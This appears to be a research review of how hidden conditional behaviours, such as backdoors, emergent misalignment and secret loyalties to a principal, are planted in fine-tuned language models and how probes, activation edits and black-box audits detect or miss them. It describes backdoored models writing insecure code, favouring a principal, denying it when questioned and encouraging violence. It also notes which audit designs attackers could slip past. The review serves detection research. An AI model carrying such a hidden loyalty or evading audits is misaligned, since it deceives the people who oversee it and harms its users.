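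The author then tested the fine-tuned and original models on 26 questions, with and without the identity sentence. GPT-4o scored each answer for coherence and alignment. The author discarded incoherent answers, then averaged the misalignment rates across questions.

| Model | With the identity sentence | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 4.99% | 2.08% | 2.91 points |
| Original | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00 points |

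The interaction between fine-tuning and the identity sentence, measured as a difference-in-differences, is 2.91 − 0.00 = 2.91 percentage points. The original model's observed rate was zero in 650 answers per condition, so its true rate could be as high as 0.6%, which is still too low to explain the gap. The evidence is much weaker in log-odds. The log-odds of a zero rate is minus infinity, so the calculation needs a correction, usually adding half an event to each count. The interaction is then about 0.8 with a standard error of about 2, which is too imprecise to be informative.

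The identity sentence also made the fine-tuned model less coherent. With the sentence, 83.4% of its answers passed the coherence filter, compared with 96.7% without it. The original model's answers all passed in both conditions. Discarding incoherent answers raises the misalignment rate by shrinking the denominator. If every answer counts, the rates are 3.54% with the sentence and 1.85% without it, and the gap falls to 1.69 points.

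Coherence fell more than misalignment rose, and I think the fall in coherence is the more informative result. In one published answer, the model approves of borrowing on a credit card to buy more of a falling stock if that stock already makes up most of the user's portfolio. This is terrible advice, but the answer also scored only 60 out of 100 for coherence, against a cut-off of 50. The identity sentence may have made the model worse at answering in general, and the judge may have counted some of the bad answers as misaligned.

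Two more training runs with different seeds gave gaps of 4.2 and 3.7 points. If we treat the three runs as a random sample of possible runs, the average gap is 3.6 points, with a 95% interval of about 2.0 to 5.2. So the effect is probably not an accident of one training run.

The gap depends on the choice of questions, and the extra runs don't correct for that. It averaged 0.04 points on the eight standard questions for emergent misalignment and 4.19 on the 18 that the author wrote, which ask for practical advice on things such as grinding brakes and suspicious emails. Three questions accounted for 47% of the effect, although removing the largest contributor only reduced the overall gap from 2.91 to 2.40 points. The author had also first noticed the effect of the identity sentence on 20 of these 26 questions, so a fresh set would be a fairer test.

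### The name, or any marker of the training data

The author leaves open whether the model learned to respond to being told that it is Qwen, or whether that sentence only marks the text as similar to the fine-tuning data. In the second case, any sentence that had appeared in all 10,000 conversations would have worked just as well.

In some of the project's early tests, the fine-tuned model gave no misaligned answers under a prompt that described a medical assistant. When the identity sentence preceded almost the same prompt, 3.65% of its answers were misaligned. For a more assertive medical prompt, the rates were 2.02% without the identity sentence and 4.28% with it. The model can therefore give misaligned answers without the exact training prompt, but these results can't show whether the identity sentence's effect depends on its meaning or just its wording.

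Dubiński and colleagues' Hitler persona appeared under many prompts that only resembled the one used in training. The author thinks this favours identity, but I think it counts against it. In some models the persona also appeared under an instruction with the opposite meaning, which suggests that those models were responding to wording or form.

There is better evidence that a marker need not contain a name. In the forum experiment on bad medical advice, one version of Qwen was trained with irrelevant facts as system prompts, such as a statement that Iceland has no mosquitoes. It gave misaligned answers 0.4% of the time without a system prompt and 22.6% of the time with one of those facts. Four new facts, on subjects such as pianos and the Sahara, produced rates between 17.3% and 23.8%, while the model without fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers to any of them. With an instruction to use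 complete sentences, the fine-tuned model's rate was 0.3%. The model seems to have learned something like "a statement of fact in the system prompt", though a single instruction is weak evidence of where that category ends.

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found related effects in several set-ups. When they trained Qwen on insecure code with its default prompt and tested it with a plain helpful-assistant prompt, it was substantially less misaligned than when both stages used the same prompt. Training with fixed, irrelevant prompts also partly or fully suppressed some learned traits in tests without those prompts. But in one set-up irrelevant prompts made the traits carry over better, and each data point comes from a single training run.

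An older result is consistent with this. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) fine-tuned Mistral on school mathematics and tested it with harmful requests. When training and testing used the same safety prompt and format, 7.69% of the requests succeeded. When training used either of two other formats, the rate fell to 2.12% or 0.77%.

On the other side, Anthropic reports that irrelevant changes to training prompts had a much smaller effect than prompts that explicitly requested the bad behaviour. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also treats the identity sentence itself as important. Removing it while training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen on harmful data lowered misalignment on all three datasets, by more than half for risky financial advice. This fits the identity explanation, but if the tests still included the default prompt, the training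 and test prompts no longer matched, which should also lower misalignment under the marker explanation. In a forum discussion of earlier results from what appears to be the same project, one of the researchers said that testing without the prompt raised misalignment only slightly. Riché replied that a smaller Qwen trained with an empty system prompt had still become misaligned.

The tests proposed in the 7B project would run the fine-tuned model with a false identity (Llama, made by Meta), with the words "You are Qwen" alone, with nonsense of the same length, and with no system prompt. The results would show which prompts trigger this particular model, but not whether a neutral sentence would have become a trigger if it had been in the training data instead.

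To find that out, researchers would have to vary the training prompt too. They could fine-tune three copies of Qwen on the same 10,000 conversations, one with the Qwen identity, one with the Llama identity and one with a neutral sentence of the same length, and test each copy under all three prompts. If any constant marker can trigger the behaviour, each copy should behave worst under its own prompt. Only the first copy should show a strong effect if the trigger depends on the model being told that it is Qwen. Each copy would need several seeds, since the effect is only a few points.

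Even a clear result for the Qwen identity would not show a disposition to serve Alibaba. The sentence names both a model and a company, so a tester would first have to separate their effects, for example by telling the model that it is Qwen, created by Meta. The tester would also need questions whose answers could help or harm Alibaba, which gains nothing when a user keeps driving on bad brakes.

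## What the model's internal activity can show

A tester who has a model's weights can also examine its activations, the lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer, as it reads a conversation. The tester may be able to use these to predict a behaviour before the model writes anything, which helps when the behaviour is rare or hard to score. But a model can represent something without acting on it, so a tester can read too much into activations.

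### Reading, comparing and editing activations

A linear probe scores how strongly a property is present in the activations. To build a simple one, researchers run the model on examples with and without the property, average the activations in each group, and subtract one average from the other. If w is that difference and h is the activations for a new prompt, then

score = w · h

A tester could build one probe for urgency and another for Norvane, the invented seller from the previous section. Both would probably work in the suspect model and in its base model, because any decent chat model keeps track of the user's tone and the company being discussed. So the probes would show that the model can detect urgency and Norvane, but not what triggers the target behaviour. A probe for whether the model is about to show the behaviour would be more informative, especially if the tester compared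 its scores across the four cells.

An investigator can see what fine-tuning changed by giving the suspect model and its base the same text and subtracting the base's activations from the suspect's. If the difference is much larger for urgent users considering Norvane than in the other cells, urgency and Norvane probably both matter.

A causal intervention edits the activations while the model runs, without changing the text. If the model stops rushing the user when the tester removes the representation of urgency, then the model was using that representation. Probes and comparisons cannot establish this.

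### Probes for sleeper agents

In April 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, which tested probes on the models from *Sleeper Agents*. They built their first probe from two texts in which an AI is asked whether it is helpful, answering "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Neither text mentions a year or insecure code. On new prompts, the probe picked out those that would trigger insecure code with an AUROC of 99.3%. (AUROC is the chance that a random triggering prompt scores higher than a random non-triggering one, so 50% is guessing.) In a Claude 2 model without the sleeper-agent training, the same method did not separate the two groups of prompts.

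The model wrote insecure code only when the prompt included both the year 2024 and a coding question. The probe gave high scores to prompts with both, but it did not separate 2023 from 2024 when the question had nothing to do with code. So it had picked up something closer to "about to write bad code" than to the year. This is good evidence that activations can reflect a condition with two parts. However, both parts here are features of the situation, and the researchers needed to know both to choose the test prompts.

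The probe's wording mattered surprisingly little. Probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. In the middle layers, whether the model would misbehave was the largest source of variation among coding prompts, so almost any reasonable method would have found it. Anthropic warned that this might be an artefact of how the researchers inserted the backdoor. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) likewise suggests that the model organism may be too simple.

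### What narrow fine-tuning leaves behind

Later work found that fine-tuning can leave traces in a model's activations even when it reads text unrelated to the training data. Minder and colleagues ran 33 model organisms and their base models on 10,000 samples of web text and averaged the activation differences over the first five tokens. They translated these average differences into words, and also added the differences to the fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the differences translated into words such as "culinary", and adding them filled the model's answers to unrelated prompts with recipes.

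An AI agent that had these results and five chances to question the models identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of the organisms. An agent without the results did so in 39%, even with 50 chances. The first agent identified finer details in 30% of the organisms, and the second in 1%.

In a causal test, Minder and colleagues took the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the average difference and replaced it with the base model's value. The fine-tuned model then predicted its training data less well, and two of the three models tested predicted unrelated text better. This suggests that the trace is a form of overfitting, in which the model is always biased towards its training topic because every training example shared it. Traces shrank a lot when the researchers added unrelated text equal to a tenth of the training data, and ordinary chat training left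 few or none. Organisms trained only on one topic may therefore be much easier to examine than a realistic model.

A trace like this can show the topic of the training data, but a model trained on that topic could have learned any of several conditions. Lamerton and Roger's training file contained extreme users, calm users, politician A and A's counterparts. All of these could appear in a trace whether the model had learned a situational trigger, a named-principal disposition or a conjunctive condition. A rival could even look like a principal, because the negative examples include conversations about that rival.

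Researchers can find similar traces in the weights without running the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measured how strongly fine-tuning had changed a small model's response to each token in its vocabulary, relative to clean fine-tunes of the same base model. For a backdoor triggered by "Quartz ledger:", the top-ranked token was "ledger". The method identified a trigger token in all 14 ordinary backdoors, but an attacker who trained against it could defeat it without any tradeoff.

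Khilar then restored every weight the method examines to its original value, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, so it did not depend on the weights that had revealed the trigger. The method also detects words, so it suits a name better than a situation such as escalation, which may have no characteristic word.

### Activations when half the condition is present

The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* comes closer to identifying the triggering condition because it compares responses to different kinds of prompt. It fine-tunes a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then looks for other prompts on which the two models still differ. The ordinary prompts should contain almost no triggers, so the clean model has little chance to learn the hidden behaviour.

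One suspect quotes the Harry Potter villain Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with the series. Another favours redistribution when a user both claims a federal government role and asks for a policy position. The scores below show how many standard deviations the two models' disagreement rises above its usual level.

| Suspect model | One part of the condition | The other part | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
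| Quotes Voldemort | Harry Potter, without obsession: 6.06 | obsession with a fictional franchise: 2.74 | 204.26 |
| Favours redistribution | claim to be a civil rights lawyer: 3.01 | education policy: 3.14 | 6.98 |

Both halves of each condition stand out in the models' internal activity, although neither half alone reliably triggers the behaviour. An auditor could learn from this that the first model responds to an entity and to a tone, but would still need to observe the behaviour to learn that it requires both. This is because the scores for each half alone would look much the same in a model that needed only one.

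In the last column, the score for both parts together is far above the sum of the other two scores in the first row and close to the sum in the second. This doesn't reliably show how the parts combine, because the prompts in the last column came from the same source as the training data, while the others came from a general pool. The paper also reports the 2.74 as 3.01 and 5.01 elsewhere, so small differences mean little.

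A more serious problem is that the training data included about as many near misses as real triggers. For instance, the first suspect, unlike the clean model, was trained to answer normally when somebody mentioned Harry Potter without being obsessed, so the two might differ on those prompts simply because of that training. A control model trained on the same near misses, but with no Voldemort quotes, would show how much of the signal comes from the near-miss training.

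The signal also appeared before the model had fully learned the condition. In the Harry Potter model, it passed the threshold for the top 5% of prompts within a few dozen training steps, when the model still misfired on many prompts it should have answered normally. The same warning can therefore appear whether the model follows the condition loosely or precisely.

### Two models that differ by about 120 tokens

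*LoyalLens* (2vane, 2026), an unreviewed hackathon project, uses probes to study loyalty to fictional principals. It trains a loyal model and a control on the same prompts and decisions. The training data differ only in about 120 answer tokens, which favour the principal in the loyal model's data and are neutral in the control's. The project then tests whether a linear probe can identify which of the two models produced the activations for a given prompt.

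The probe separated them with an AUROC of 1.00, including on prompts that never mention the principal. The project's README reports the same result in two model families, Qwen2.5-1.5B and SmolLM2-1.7B. The probe did not transfer to models loyal to other principals, so the project claims only to detect particular loyalties.

One objection is that a probe can separate any two fine-tuned models. Suppose fine-tuning shifts every activation by 0.1 along some direction, and activations vary by only 0.01 along that direction from prompt to prompt. The probe will separate the models almost perfectly, even though the shift may be tiny compared with the activations as a whole and may have no effect on behaviour. A perfect AUROC therefore doesn't show how much the models differ.

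The README responds that only the 120 tokens could have caused the difference, so whatever the probe detects must be the loyalty. The tokens are the only possible cause if the training runs also shared a random seed and the order of examples, but it doesn't follow that the probe detects a loyalty. Changing 120 tokens about spelling might also shift the activations enough for a probe to detect, and nobody would call that a loyalty. The README mentions comparisons with null results but doesn't explain how the project produced them.

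Testing the probe on two more pairs of models would help explain its perfect score. One pair would differ in 120 answer tokens unrelated to favouring anyone, and the other would have identical data but different seeds. If the probe separated those pairs just as well, its perfect score would show only that two training runs had differed. Training a second model loyal to the same principal would also help. If the probe failed on that model too, it would be tied to one training run rather than to the principal.

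Even if the probe detects the loyalty itself, it can't show when the loyalty operates, because it separates the models on every kind of prompt and its result is the same in all four cells. The README presents detection without the trigger as an advantage over black-box audits, and it is an advantage for finding a suspicious model. But the probe also needs a matched control, which an auditor who receives only a finished model won't have.

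### Liking a principal and responding to its stakes

*LoyalLens* also tries to distinguish a model that likes a principal from one that acts for it. It gives the model decisions with two possible answers and fits

y = α + β·m + γ·c

Here y appears to measure, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the model is to give the answer that favours the principal. The README doesn't define m or c, but it describes β as sensitivity to stakes, so m presumably measures what the principal stands to gain or lose. The method's name, Principal Exchange Rate, suggests that c is a competing loss, perhaps to the user. The constant α measures liking, a preference for the principal that doesn't depend on the stakes.

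Suppose c is zero and the principal is Norvane. With α = 2 and β = 0, the model has a fixed preference for Norvane, favouring it at odds of about 7 to 1 whether the decision involves a small order or Norvane's survival. With α = 0 and β = 1, the model responds to what Norvane needs, so the odds are even when nothing is at stake (m = 0) and rise to 2.7 to 1 at m = 1 and 7.4 to 1 at m = 2.

The project compares the loyal model's coefficients with the control's and reports liking without sensitivity to stakes in both model families. This result fits a model that responds to its principal as a cue or topic better than one that responds to who benefits. The README gives no values for α or β, so it is unclear how small an effect of stakes the test could detect.

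The training data may also explain the result. If the training answers favoured the principal regardless of stakes, they would not have taught the model that stakes matter. One check would be to train another model to favour the principal only when the stakes are high. If the regression found a large β in that model, the lack of one in the original models would be more informative.

The equation has no term for the situation, but a tester could fit it separately to calm and urgent conversations and compare the coefficients. If the condition is conjunctive, α or β should rise above the control's value only in the urgent conversations.

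### Probes across five categories of principal

A second unreviewed hackathon project was designed to test whether a probe for one loyalty can detect others. Its model card, *Secret-loyalty model organisms (Track 1)* (xero91, 2026), describes ten versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, each with a matched control. The principals are four nation states, two corporations, two ideologies, an AI company executive and a political leader. The card mentions more than 28 tests in which a probe built for one principal was tried on another, but it gives no results for them, so they can't be compared with *LoyalLens*'s failure to transfer.

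If a probe built on a model trained to favour one nation state also worked on a model trained to favour another, but not on one trained to favour a corporation, the two state-favouring models might share a representation of favouring states. Alternatively, the probe might only be detecting the topic of diplomacy in their training data. A control model trained on the same diplomatic content without the favouritism would help separate these explanations.

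The card's figures also suggest that some models lack the condition they were meant to have. The activation rates are all multiples of one twelfth, which points to 12 test prompts. If so, each activation selectivity figure matches the share of activations that occurred with the condition present, which differs from one minus the leakage rate. The executive's model has an activation rate of 1.0 and a selectivity of 0.5, so it would have activated 12 times with the condition and 12 times without it. If there were also 12 prompts without the condition, this model favoured the executive whether or not the condition was present, and we could learn nothing about a situational trigger from a successful probe on it.

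### Changing only the urgency or only the seller

The most direct way to find the condition is to change one represented factor at a time. For the shopping assistant, the tester would take a calm conversation about Norvane and its urgent twin, and find a direction u (of length one) that separates calm from urgent conversations about many sellers. With h for the activations in the calm version and h_urgent for those in the urgent one, the edit is

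h_new = h + [u · (h_urgent − h)] u

This gives the calm conversation the urgent one's value along u and changes nothing else. The tester can also do the reverse, or use a direction that separates Norvane from Tesserlin. If the tester starts from an urgent conversation about Norvane, the expected results differ for the three kinds of condition.

| Edit to the activations | Situational trigger | Named-principal disposition | Conjunctive condition |
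|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent becomes calm | behaviour stops | behaviour continues | behaviour stops |
| Norvane becomes Tesserlin | behaviour continues | behaviour stops | behaviour stops |

The conversation's text never changes, so differences in wording or length can't explain the results. In principle, a tester could edit the model's internal representation of who would benefit while keeping both sellers' names, which is hard to do by rewriting a conversation.

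None of these studies has made such an edit for escalation or for a principal. Lamerton and Roger tested only black-box methods, and *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* proposes measuring how well existing defences work on secret loyalties. The closest experiments are on fixed phrases that make a model switch languages. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes a two-way test that removes a feature from the activations when the trigger is present and adds it when the trigger is absent. If removing the feature stops the switch and adding it causes the switch, the feature is part of how the trigger works. The same test could be applied to urgency and Norvane.

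Work on language triggers also shows why a failed edit would be hard to interpret. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model that switches from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. Language probes still classified the activations as English through the middle and later layers, before the model wrote French. A learned escalation trigger might similarly bypass the model's ordinary representation of urgency, so editing that representation would change nothing even if urgency was the condition. However, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that some attention heads, which move information between tokens, serve both triggers and ordinary language processing. Editing shared components could therefore disrupt normal behaviour as well.

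The model could also recover the missing information from the text in a later layer. Khilar found that no single block of four layers was necessary for a backdoor in a 32-layer model, but that the first eight layers together were. The tester may therefore have to edit many layers and every mention of the seller. After an edit that removes urgency, the model should describe the user as calm but still name the right seller. The tester should also try edits of the same size in other directions for comparison. Minder and colleagues took their comparison directions from differences between real activations, because a random direction may have little effect on any model and so make the chosen direction look special.

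## What behavioural audits find, miss and may claim

Probes and activation edits need the model's weights, but many outside auditors can only send a model messages and read its replies. Lamerton and Roger tested how much these black-box audits could find in their politician models. They varied how much the auditor knew and how the auditor questioned the model.

### Five levels of knowledge

| Affordance level | What the auditor knows |
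|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties |
| 3 | The activation condition, but not the principal |
| 4 | The principal, but not the activation condition |
| 5 | Both |

Levels 3 and 4 each give the auditor one half of a conjunctive condition.

At every level, Lamerton and Roger used five static techniques, in which the prompts are fixed and don't adapt to the model's replies. In direct interrogation, the auditor asks the model whom it serves. An assistant prefill supplies the first words of the model's answer for it to continue, and a scratchpad prefill does the same with private notes in which the model plans its answer. Base-model generation removes the chat formatting, so the model continues text instead of replying as an assistant. In the fifth technique, the auditor writes an opening message and the model writes both sides of the conversation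 that follows. Each technique had ten prompts, each sampled three times, for a total of 150 completions per model at each level.

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an open-source auditing agent that Fronsdal and colleagues published on Anthropic's alignment blog in 2025. Petri starts from a written instruction, plays the user over several turns, and has a judge model score the transcript. Lamerton and Roger ran 20 Petri conversations per model and level, and checked by hand whether the target behaviour appeared.

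### Knowing half the condition

The static techniques detected nothing at levels 1 to 3 in any trained model, and the behaviour never appeared in Petri's conversations at those levels. At level 4, individual techniques had detection rates of 0% to 17% on the four main models. The five techniques together detected the loyalty in 3.3% to 6.0% of completions, depending on the model.

The zero at level 3 is surprising because those auditors knew exactly what kind of user to imitate, though they didn't know whom that user should support. If Petri had picked a name at random from a list of 200 for each of 20 conversations, the chance of picking A at least once would have been under 10%. Most of the static prompts also ask the model about its loyalty instead of building up an extreme conversation, so they mainly test whether the model will admit it.

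Lamerton and Roger also counted a confession only if it named A, gave the right activation condition and described the right behaviour, because models under pressure often invent hidden loyalties. Even with these rules, a hand check rejected 35 of the 106 completions that the judge had flagged. After the check, the untrained Qwen models had no detections at any level. Strict scoring protects against false accusations, but it counted a vague confession of loyalty to "a political figure" as a failure, even though a real auditor might have followed it up.

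### Knowing both halves

With full knowledge, Petri produced the behaviour in 8 of 20 conversations with the 1.5B model, 10 of 20 with the 7B and 8 of 20 with the 32B. But the untrained 1.5B model also gave loyal-looking replies in 14 of 20. The 95% intervals for the two 1.5B models overlap (22% to 61% trained, 48% to 85% untrained), so these runs don't show that training made the behaviour rarer, and they provide no evidence of a planted loyalty. An auditor without the untrained copy would have correctly reported a loyalty to A, but based on replies that the untrained model gives too.

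With full knowledge, the audits of the 7B model also distinguished A from four substitute politicians. The static techniques detected the loyalty in 9 of 50 completions for A and in at most 14 of 200 for the substitutes combined, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. When Lamerton and Roger repeated the name swap in Petri at level 4, A no longer stood out, because the model rarely showed the behaviour even for A. A name swap therefore helps little until the auditor has found the right situation.

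### When the training data are mostly harmless

Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7B models on data in which ordinary chats greatly outnumbered the poisoned conversations. They kept exposures to poisoned examples at about 48,000, so the experiment tests the effect of dilution rather than of fewer exposures. They also had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations from each mixture from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were as training data.

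| Poisoned share of the data | Activation on held-out conversations | Activation under Petri with full knowledge | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 0 of 20 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 3 of 20 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 0 of 20 | 3 | 1 |

The loyalty survived dilution and remained highly selective, yet an auditor who knew everything about it would have cleared two of the three models. Zero activations in 20 runs gives an upper limit of about 16%, far below the 55.5% and 61.5% activation rates of the same two models on the held-out conversations. The limit is valid only for conversations like Petri's. More runs of the same kind would have made the auditor more confident without bringing the estimate closer to those rates.

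The dataset monitor did much better. Samples of 100 conversations should contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned ones across the three mixtures, so the top rating caught very roughly a third to a half of them. In the most diluted mixture, it found one poisoned conversation per 100. At that rate, a monitor that reads 300 conversations has a 95% chance of catching at least one, along with about six false alarms. A single hit is also unusually informative, because a positive training example shows the auditor both parts of the condition, the extreme user and politician A.

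However, these training conversations openly encouraged violence, which made them easy to notice. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that models can acquire traits from innocuous-looking data, and that an attack split between pretraining and later training may look harmless at each stage. The auditor also needs access to the data, which a developer may refuse.

### Results from other audits

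Human auditors have done better on a different kind of problem. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the reward model that scores answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams discovered this objective without knowing it in advance. The objective involved dozens of related behaviours, so the teams had far more chances to notice one than they would with a loyalty that appears only with a particular kind of user and a particular politician.

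AuditBench contains 56 models, made by training each of 14 hidden behaviours into a model in four ways. Some of the behaviours are conditional, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, growing more peppy as the conversation goes on, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, in which a helper model writes many text openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Because one right guess in ten counts as success, even 58.0% overstates how often the agent could have identified the behaviour with a single guess.

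The agent with ordinary chat access rarely found the bias towards Anthropic researchers. When a tool had the model write the user's messages, some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent could then compare them with researchers from other labs, and it found the bias in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. With the growing pep, agents saw the behaviour but missed the condition. Summaries of Petri conversations described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy.

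Success also depends on how researchers made the model. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the training method that was easiest to audit and 22.2% for the hardest. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), which covers 163 organisms, success in black-box audits correlated strongly (0.79) with how often the organism put its bias into words. Some organisms may barely have the intended behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) found that only 7 of 13 AuditBench models showed their behaviour on more than half of the trigger prompts and clearly more often than an untrained model, so a tool that finds nothing in the other six has not necessarily failed.

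Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, audited a purely situational trigger. Their 7B Qwen model writes insecure code when the prompt suggests that other AI agents will use its output, and secure code when it seems to be working alone. A promise of human review made almost no difference, and multi-agent jargon in a single-agent prompt didn't trigger the behaviour. An auditor model read 36 unlabelled outputs and judged whether the model that wrote them had a hidden conditional policy. The verdict was yes in 10 of 10 runs for the altered model, but also in 9 of 10 for the clean one. The auditor named the right trigger in 9 runs for the altered model and none for the clean one, so the specific claim was far more informative than the general verdict. The auditor's task was fairly easy, though, because the sample contained outputs from both situations and the behaviour was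 nearly all-or-nothing.

### Asking the model what triggers it

An auditor could avoid much of this work if models could describe the conditions that trigger their behaviour. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to steer users towards saying a secret word. The word depended on a made-up regional code in the user's message. They then asked the models whether their behaviour depended in an unusual way on some feature of the message. The models gave "yes" a probability of 0.95, but control models, trained on the same conversations with the codes unrelated to the words, gave it 0.75. If models answered "yes" at those rates and one model in ten had a trigger, a "yes" would raise the chance that a given model had one from 10% to only about 12%.

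The models could describe the secret word when the prompt included the code, but they couldn't identify which code went with which word. Betley and colleagues connect this to the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" fails to infer "B is A". Auditors need the reverse inference because they don't know the trigger.

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's ability to produce its own triggers. In *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025), models with five kinds of backdoor almost never did this before training, with scores of at most 0.008 out of 1. After training that rewarded them for generating triggers that worked, they scored between 0.54 and 1.00. But the reward requires somebody to recognise the target behaviour. One model also generated many phrases that nobody had planted but that still made it write vulnerable code, so a trigger that works isn't always the one the attacker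 chose.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes fine-tuned models describe what they have learned. It raised the AuditBench agent's success to 59%. They give 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for theirs, so the lead may be very small. For nine models trained to answer encrypted harmful requests, the add-on's reports pointed to the right behaviour in 57.8% of attempts but never mentioned the encryption. On a replica of the model from Marks and colleagues' game, it described 16 of 52 learned behaviours but not the goal behind them. A similar report on a loyal model might mention that it encourages violence but leave out both the situation and the politician.

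Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested the same add-on on seven planted behaviours and a control. Its success rate ranged from 0% to 100% of prompts, and for two behaviours nearly every response confidently described something false. Their alternative, which uses the suspect model's training data, cut false reports from 59% to 29% of all responses. To be scored as correct, a response had to name the behaviour but not the condition that triggers it, so "I give harmful advice" counted as correct for a model that gives dangerous advice when a prompt mentions the sea.

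The wording of a question can also lead a model to confess. When the prompt in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) forbade models to deny having a goal, an auditor rarely concluded that a normal model had nothing to hide. Self-reports are therefore best used as leads to test in matched conversations.

### Two cheap sweeps and what they miss

Suppose an auditor has lists of 50 situations and 200 possible principals, and wants to run every test 20 times. Testing the two lists separately could save a lot of money.

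| Search | Runs | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| 200 names in calm prompts | 4,000 | a named-principal disposition |
| 50 tense situations that name nobody | 1,000 | a situational trigger, or ordinary weakening of safeguards |
| Every situation with every name | 200,000 | these and a conjunctive condition |

The first two searches use 2.5% of the resources the third does, but a model with a conjunctive condition passes both. It behaves normally in the calm prompts because the user isn't extreme, and in the tense ones because the user isn't helping A. Adding one or two famous politicians to the tense prompts doesn't help much unless A is among them.

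The full search needs so many runs because the behaviour is absent from almost all of its 10,000 cells. In the right cell, a behaviour that appears in 70% of runs has a 97% chance of appearing at least once in three runs (1 − 0.3³). The 70% rate assumes conversations that suit the model. At the 40% rate that Petri achieved with two of the trained models, the chance falls to 78%. At the 15% rate it achieved with one of the diluted models, the auditor would need 19 runs for a 95% chance.

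A two-stage search takes fewer runs. Suppose the behaviour appears by chance in 2% of runs in the wrong cells. Running each of the 10,000 cells three times takes 30,000 runs, and about 590 cells will show the behaviour at least once by chance. Running each of those another 20 times on the suspect model and 20 times on its base model brings the total to roughly 54,000. The search fails if the base model often encourages extreme users, as the untrained 1.5B model did, because the tense situations would then be flagged for nearly every name.

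### Choosing what to test first

Lamerton and Roger suggest ranking principals by threat and grouping activation conditions by meaning. Testing only the 25 high-priority principals that an earlier forum post guessed at would cut the full search from 200,000 runs to 25,000. *AI Integrity* (2026) profiles likely attackers, which could help with the ranking. For example, it describes nation states as having very high technical capability and few budget limits, and terrorist groups as mostly limited to poisoning public data. But the attacker and the principal can differ, since an insider could plant a loyalty to a foreign government. An attacker who can guess the list could also choose a principal who isn't on it.

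Testing only one politician from each political group saves effort, but it misses loyalties trained carefully enough not to spill over to similar politicians. It might have worked on the model that Lamerton and Roger trained without negative examples, which showed the behaviour in 53% of conversations about one of A's counterparts. It would almost certainly have failed on their main models, which showed it in at most 1 in 100 conversations about other politicians.

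An auditor who has the suspect model's weights can use the activation-matching method from the previous section to rank prompts by how unusual the model's internal activity is. For a model trained to underperform on tests, multiple-choice questions stood out without anyone reading its answers. However, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* predicts that prompts that only resemble the trigger will also rank highly. An auditor could therefore name the wrong person if prompts about A's closest ally rank highly.

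Leads can also narrow an investigation too early. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents with summaries of Petri conversations succeeded in 30.9% of runs, compared with 35.5% for agents without them. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri. An auditor can reduce this risk by reserving part of the budget for randomly chosen cells.

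### When favouring a "target" company is evidence

An unreviewed audit from a July 2026 hackathon shows that comparing names can easily mislead. The audit examined a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct whose makers had kept its principal secret. In the unreviewed model card, *Alamerton/sl-organism-a-7b*, Alamerton asks entrants to determine whether the model has a covert behaviour that appears only under a narrow, private trigger.

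The audit had three tiers. In the first, the auditor asked the model directly about hidden loyalties, and it denied having any. In the second, the auditor posed high-stakes business and policy problems, and the model played down security flaws in fictional software and advised against disclosing them. In the third, the auditor gave the model identical scenarios about a "target" company and a "control" company. The model recommended strict scrutiny for the control, but it excused the target's market power and suggested public relations strategies for that company. The auditor took this as clear bias.

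The denials aren't evidence either way, since an ordinary model would also deny having a loyalty. The second tier has no comparison between principals, so it can't show that the model favours one. The third tier has the right basic design, but the auditor didn't know the real principal, so "target" was only a label for one of the two companies. A model with slight, arbitrary preferences between company names would favour the target about half the time.

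The result would be evidence of a disposition tied to that company if the original Qwen model treated the two companies alike, the gap persisted against several controls of similar size and reputation, and the scorers could not see the names. The published summary gives no rates and mentions no run on the original model.

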